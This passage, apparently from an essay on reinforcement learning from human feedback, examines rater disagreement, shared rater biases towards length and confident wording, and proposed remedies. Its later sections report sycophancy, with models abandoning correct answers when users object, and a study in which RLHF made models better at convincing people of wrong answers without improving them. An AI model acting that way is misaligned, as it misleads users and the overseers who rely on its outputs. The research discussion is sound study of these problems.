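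The models' ranking depended on who was asked. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people also gave unstable rankings, and PRISM's regional groups outside Britain and the United States were probably not much larger.

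The researchers also simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 men from the US sample tended to choose models that the sample as a whole liked less than those chosen by panels of 100 representative people. Panels of 100 White participants chose models that the whole sample liked more on average, but that non-White participants liked less.

Participants in the US sample chose even the most popular model's reply only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because individual participants score inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points.

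The DICES dataset shows differences between groups of raters more clearly. In one conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that the tree would be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that the history of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to it.

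That is a large gap, though with only 48 raters the true one could be anywhere from about 7 to 61 points. Race accounts for only about 12% of the variation in their answers. The rest is variation within each group, since three in ten Black raters did not call the reply unsafe and more than a third of White raters did. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

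Across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each rater and each conversation had its own tendency towards "unsafe" ratings. The model explained about 59% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%, because the raters' individual tendencies already included any effect of their background. On their own, the added factors explained 28%. But the phase of collection had the strongest effect of all, and the phases differed in their raters and conversations. Demographics therefore explain less than 28%, though Homan and colleagues do not report how much less.

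Race and gender had little clear effect separately, but some combinations of the two did. For example, the odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about half as high for East Asian women as for White men. However, letting race interact with the other factors raised the 28% only to 30%, and some groups were very small, such as the ten Indigenous raters.

A newer study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), found even less difference between groups. Ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each of many everyday scenarios, and all the demographic groups chose actions that showed a given trait about equally often. The groups may still have disagreed about particular scenarios. For instance, two groups could each prefer the more assertive action in half of the scenarios but pick opposite halves.

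These results suggest that a rater's background matters for some subjects but poorly predicts what any one person will think. A demographically balanced pool can prevent one group's view from dominating, but most disagreement among raters will remain.

### Error or legitimate difference?

Some researchers treat this disagreement as error in applying a standard. A company decides how its chatbot should behave, writes guidelines, and pays raters to apply them. On this view, a rater who adds a point for bullets has made a mistake, which the company can address with clearer instructions, more training or different raters. Agreement among HelpSteer2's raters did rise after its team clarified the guidelines and removed some of them, and people who contradict themselves must be wrong at least once. But Huang and colleagues, whose method assumes one true preference for each pair, present that assumption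 as a statistical convenience and say they don't mean that every question has a single correct answer.

Others argue that people want different things, and that an average mostly reflects what the largest group wants. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately call differences between raters diversity instead of bias. On this view, stricter instructions may produce compliance instead of real agreement. PRISM defined no standard, so a participant's unusual taste cannot be an error. The researchers found 14 people who had asked the chatbots whether God exists, half of them religious and half not, and no guideline could settle which of them was right about the best reply.

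In DICES, safety specialists at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases (30% of the total), the specialists considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe. Either about a hundred people missed dangers that specialists could see, or the company's rules are stricter than most people would like. The raters answered questions on both kinds of issue. One was about misinformation, which someone can check, and others were about whether the chatbot had broken company policy by promoting brands or celebrities.

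When developers treat a real difference between raters as error, they remove a minority's wishes from the reward. They may also make the opposite mistake and model someone's random clicks as preferences. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that many ratings are preferences at all, found that removing the least consistent raters of harmful prompts reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but they did not show that the new verdicts were better.

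### Rewards that keep the differences

One option is to model each rater separately. Aroyo and colleagues report that Davani and colleagues improved predictions on subjective tasks, such as recognising hate speech, by giving each rater a separate output on a shared network. Developers can then weight every rater equally, however many labels each supplied. In the bullet example, if nine other people supplied the remaining 60% of the labels, averaging the ten people's outputs would cut the bonus from 0.4 to 0.1 points. Developers could also keep the outputs separate and give bullets to users who resemble the person who likes them. This requires many labels from each rater and some information about each user, and it works only if the rater's taste is stable.

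A reward model that predicts the whole distribution of scores can also preserve a split among raters. Such splits are easier to learn with many ratings per reply. With 104 raters, an estimated share near one half is typically off by about 5 percentage points, while three raters can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Developers still have to turn the distribution into a reward. Averaging all the scores gives a reward of 3 both to a reply that gets equal numbers of 1s and 5s and to one that everyone gives a 3. A more cautious rule, such as averaging the lowest fifth of scores, gives the first reply a 1 and the second a 3.

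Using a separate reward for each group makes a similar choice explicit. Chua and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off, even if that group makes up only 20% of users.

| | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Average over users | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Reply Y | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

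When two groups of raters disagree, averaging their ratings favours the larger group, while the MaxMin rule favours whichever group gives the lower ratings. The MaxMin rule assumes that a 2 means the same in both groups. If the smaller group rates more harshly, the chatbot will serve its tastes even when its members are no less satisfied. Grouping people by race or gender also leaves most of the disagreement inside each group, and adding more categories leaves fewer raters in each.

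Chua and colleagues propose in *Hidden Consensus* that training should preserve every acceptable reply to a prompt instead of a single winner. In their Malaysian study, all three people who judged replies to a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work accepted one with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations. The researchers argue that choosing only the most accepted reply discards other acceptable ones and can misrepresent which replies have the most support. Of the three replies to each prompt, the first won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, although the second had more acceptances in total.

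The tie-breaking method may explain the reversal. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more replies tied for the most acceptances, which is more than enough ties to produce the first reply's lead of 21. The evidence for widespread agreement on several replies is also weak under a stricter test. On 21.5% of prompts, all three people accepted at least two replies, but random acceptance at the same overall rate would produce this result on about 18%.

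Their general argument still applies, but more to some kinds of label than to others. Raters must pick a winner in a forced comparison, but they can give two replies a 5 on an absolute scale. If the rewards are equal, reinforcement learning does not favor either reply. But even a slight difference in rewards can lead the chatbot to give one reply almost every time. Suppose the two replies about Gaza were equally likely at first and earned rewards equal to the share of people who accepted them, 1 for the practical reply and 0.67 for the other. With a β of 0.5, the best policy gives the practical reply 66% of the time, but with a β of 0.1 it does so 97% of the time. Developers who want to keep both replies would therefore have to change the chatbot's training as well as the labels. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model or a chatbot, so they have not tested how well any such change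 works.

### Facts and tone

Disagreement between raters may or may not be a sign of error, depending largely on what they disagree about. If some raters accept 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, they are wrong, and preserving their view in the reward would make it worse. Developers should look up the date or ask a specialist. If raters disagree about whether a reply should include a joke, there may be nothing to correct, and the best reply depends on the user.

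Many cases don't fit neatly into either category. A rater may find the chatbot's reply harmless only because they have never heard of lynching. In that case, the raters who called it unsafe know more and deserve extra weight, whatever their share of the pool. Factual questions can also have two good answers. If a user asks when Malaysia became independent, the chatbot can give both 1957 and 1963 and explain the difference, which may satisfy everyone without any change to how the project combines scores.

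Separate ratings for correctness and tone would let developers fix mistaken ratings of correctness while preserving differences of opinion about tone, provided that raters can judge the two separately. This is much harder with a single overall score. If five people give a reply 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the last two may have caught a false date or disliked the jokes. The label should be close to 2 if they caught a false date, but should depend on who is asking if they disliked the jokes.

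## Biases that most raters share

If two of five raters catch a false date, their low scores give the developers a reason to look at the reply again, but if all five miss it, their scores agree and the developers see no sign of a problem.

The earlier breakdown of a score could not show this problem, because it treated the whole pool's average as the reply's quality. That average has two parts, so the full sum is:

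score = intended quality + shared bias + rater severity + particular reaction + noise

Intended quality is the score a reply deserves under the designers' instructions. The shared bias can vary between replies but is the same for every rater.

Suppose every rater adds half a point for confident wording, which appears in half of the replies. The quality that ratings are meant to measure typically varies by 0.7 points between replies, and each rater's own errors are typically 1 point.

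| Raters per reply | Raters' own errors in the average | Shared bonus for confidence | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

Averaging the ratings of a hundred raters removes nine tenths of their individual errors but none of the shared bonus. The bias also slightly raises the raters' measured reliability, because the formula counts any difference that all raters see as a real difference between replies. Without the bias, one rater's reliability would be 0.33.

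Training with a weak drift penalty would turn this half point into a habit in nearly every reply, as it would the bonus for bulleted lists. MILABOT's raters had a similar bias towards stock phrases, which its designers noticed only by reading the labels.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how a preference for longer replies affects training. The study used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, small and outdated by today's standards, and three sets of comparisons. Human raters labeled only one of the sets, about 19,600 comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, and they chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time.

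Reinforcement learning on this set lengthened the model's average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word-pieces). The researchers then grouped answers by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept answers shorter, the non-length share was 15%.

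A preference of 55.7% can have such a large effect because training amplifies it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.557 / 0.443), or 0.23. At the researchers' β of 0.04, the best policy would give the longer of two otherwise equal answers more than 99% of the time. The reward model also exaggerated the preference. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. It had learned little from most of the comparisons, and its most confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer even when the raters had chosen the shorter one.

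The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained with the learned reward. By this measure, the reward model was only slightly better than the length formula.

Raters may still be right to prefer a longer answer that covers more, and the 55.7% figure doesn't separate useful detail from padding. Raters also only partly share this preference, since Zhang and colleagues found that length and detail were a common source of disagreement.

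### Confident wording and hidden errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five chatbots write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some replies cautious and others assertive. One group of crowdworkers scored the replies from 1 to 5, and another group marked errors. The researchers also checked about 300 replies themselves.

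| Instruction to the chatbot | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

*Share of replies marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.*

Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious replies at more than half the rate that the researchers did, but in assertive replies at only about one eleventh of the researchers' rate. Each of the researchers' percentages comes from 60 replies or fewer, so assertive replies may not have contained more errors than ordinary ones. But the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors, and they missed more when the chatbot sounded sure of itself.

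Assertiveness correlated with the overall five-point scores at 0.68. Part of this correlation may be harmless, because good replies may sound more assured. But in a separate experiment with similar tasks, refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with links that did not work, so they similarly seem to have rewarded the appearance of evidence.

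RLHF can make raters more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers about long passages, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong output rose by 24.1% for the passages and 18.3% for the programs. In ordinary over-optimisation, the policy exploits errors in the reward model that people might notice. In this study the output convinced the people themselves, so showing them more of it would not have exposed the problem.

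### Agreement with the user

A third shared bias favours replies that agree with the user, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

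probability that the rater prefers A = σ(sum of each feature's effect × its value)

One formula uses features of two replies, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, to predict which reply a rater will choose. Each feature is scored 1 if it favours reply A, −1 if it favours reply B and 0 if it favours neither. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

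Because Anthropic's raters wrote the users' messages, a reply that matched the user's views often matched the rater's own. Raters with opposite opinions can therefore share a bias. If one rates replies higher for supporting a tax and another rates them higher for opposing it, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to replies that agree with the user.

Sharma and colleagues also tested five chatbots that developers have since replaced. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

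Newer evidence suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, at stages from the first training on text to the final release. They measured how firmly a model held its answer by its lead over the wrong answer that a user would suggest:

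lead = ln(probability of the model's answer / probability of the suggested answer)

If the model assigns a probability of 80% to its own answer and 10% to the suggested one, the lead is ln 8, or 2.08. A suggestion has to reduce the lead by at least that much before the model switches. Measuring the lead distinguishes a model that is unaffected by suggestions from one that is affected but started with a large lead.

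Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when it was attributed to a professor rather than an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." All the later versions changed their answers more often after this objection, including those trained only on example replies. Human ratings are therefore not needed to produce either behaviour, though they may strengthen both. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which the tendency to give way to objections grew mainly during training on preferences.

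These models are far smaller than today's leading chatbots, which may behave differently. A changed answer is also an imperfect measure of flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy has not evaluated how people perceive it.

### Raters with no settled preference

We have assumed so far that a rater has a view of the reply, even a mistaken one, but Ghafouri and colleagues question this. They argue that RLHF depends on three assumptions: people have preferences about replies, the rating task captures them, and combining many answers recovers the true signal. Most research on disagreement concerns the third assumption, but if people had no preference, combining their answers cannot recover one.

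Much of the evidence for these biases comes from surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to answer despite having no opinion. Later researchers found that offering "I don't know" as an option changes the results substantially.

Some people care about a question but form their view while answering it. They choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. Some also choose A over B but then rate B higher. Absolute ratings and graded comparisons can therefore conflict even when raters are careful.

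If raters form opinions on the spot, they tend to rely on whatever stands out, such as a reply's length or confident tone. The same features probably stand out to most people, so a lack of settled preferences can produce a shared bias as well as random noise.

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert adds a mathematical objection. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem in 1947 showing that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If a rater instead prefers C to A, no rewards for A, B and C can match all three preferences. Lambert thinks raters' preferences meet essentially none of the conditions, because they change over time, depend on context and combine many qualities.

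Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference.

| What the rater judges | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|
| The same reply at another time | No preference |
| The same content in different words | A preference formed on the spot |
| The same two replies in the opposite order | Little effort, or an effect of the order |
| Several items that involve the same value | No coherent view, or one still forming |

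One study examined people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Three pairs are too few to show how common this is, and small differences in wording might reasonably matter to some people.

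Defenders of ratings can reply that many judgements don't require a prior opinion. Whether hot water can shrink wool doesn't depend on the rater's preferences, so a rater applying written instructions mainly needs knowledge and care. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They also accept that a weak preference can be useful. If someone chooses reply A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a slight preference for A.

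Some of their evidence also has other explanations. The person who scored one reply to "Hello" so differently on three occasions may have been comparing it with different alternatives each time, since PRISM's participants rated opening replies side by side. When the researchers judged whether a case involved a preference, they relied partly on whether they could imagine a plausible one, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in the no-preference category.

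Defenders also argue that a better statistical model could absorb the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that such a model would treat meaningless scores and scores that depend on wording as the same kind of noise, differing only in amount, although developers should discard the meaningless scores and may be able to use the others. They answer the objection that repeated tests are expensive by saying that a small set of repeated items would already help. The defenders' best argument is that nobody has shown how much these ratings harm a trained chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether removing such ratings would improve a reward model.

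### What the remedies can fix

Separate scores for correctness and style help only if raters find the factual errors. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone misled the people who marked errors, even though a different group gave the main overall scores. The people marking errors also marked more factual errors in replies shown with the wrong prompt, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. This looks like the halo effect. Still, raters who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

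Time and search tools should help raters check facts that anyone can look up, but access to the tools is not enough. The same raters were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia and still missed most of the errors. They earned £0.60 per pair at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two replies for seven kinds of error. At the same rate, ten minutes per pair, as in WebGPT's comparisons, would have cost about £2.20. Extra time would do less to reduce a preference for agreeable replies, because raters can't correct that preference by looking up facts.

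Specialists can supply knowledge that most raters lack, as in the wool example, but they may like long or flattering replies as much as other raters do.

Developers can correct for length by estimating how much the reward rises with each extra word and subtracting that amount. But longer replies may deserve part of their higher score. Suppose raters add 0.5 points per extra 100 words, 0.3 for useful content and 0.2 for mere length. Developers can see only the total in the ratings, and subtracting all of it would also remove the 0.3 points for useful content.

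Singhal and colleagues tried another correction. They removed comparisons from the training data until longer and shorter replies won equally often.

| Source of the comparisons | Reward model's accuracy, before and after | Correlation of reward with length, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's human raters | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Votes on the Stack Exchange websites | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
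| Conversations labelled automatically | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

With WebGPT's labels, the correction removed the link between reward and length but left the reward model barely better than chance. It worked much better with the Stack Exchange votes, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and language model judges preferred them 57% of the time. With the automatically labelled conversations, the reward still depended heavily on length. A direct penalty for length did no better overall, because training failed on two of the three datasets. Such corrections also address only the biases that developers have thought to measure.

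A written rubric replaces a general question with specific ones. For the jumper reply, a rubric could ask, "Does the reply warn against hot water?" A rater who knows nothing about wool can answer that, so only the rubric's author needs the knowledge. But if the author believes that hot water is good for wool, every rater will repeat the mistake and their ratings will agree almost perfectly. The questions also have to be specific enough to tell raters what to look for. Hosking and colleagues asked whether each reply was factually incorrect, so raters had to find the errors themselves.

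A simple program can answer some rubric questions without a judge. Lambert's example is a prompt that asks for a reply in lowercase. He says automatic labels can work better than quality judgements in such narrow areas, but a program of this kind can't determine whether a joke is funny.

Developers can also have a language model apply a rubric or score replies directly. This is cheaper than hiring people, but model graders are biased too. GPT-4, for example, tends to favour its own replies. In the experiments on length, language-model judges preferred the longest of eight answers to an ordinary one 57% of the time for Stack Exchange questions, but did not clearly favour length on the other two datasets. Sharma and colleagues found that reward models, like people, sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. Running the same grader a hundred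 times would not remove these biases, because they would be much the same in each run.

But written instructions can improve a model grader. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to choose the best of several replies. When they added a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, the selected replies were more truthful, so the model's ordinary scores had evidently given truth too little weight. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that a grader built on a model that defers to professors might also favour replies that claim expert support, though they did not test models as graders.

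Developers can test human or model raters for a suspected bias, such as a preference for confident replies. They rewrite replies to sound more confident without changing the facts, then have different raters score the original and rewritten versions. If the confident versions average half a point more, that difference estimates the shared bias, regardless of how well the raters agree. With 100 replies, one score for each version and a typical error of 1 point per score, the estimate would usually be within about 0.3 points of the true value. This method can only test for biases that developers already suspect.
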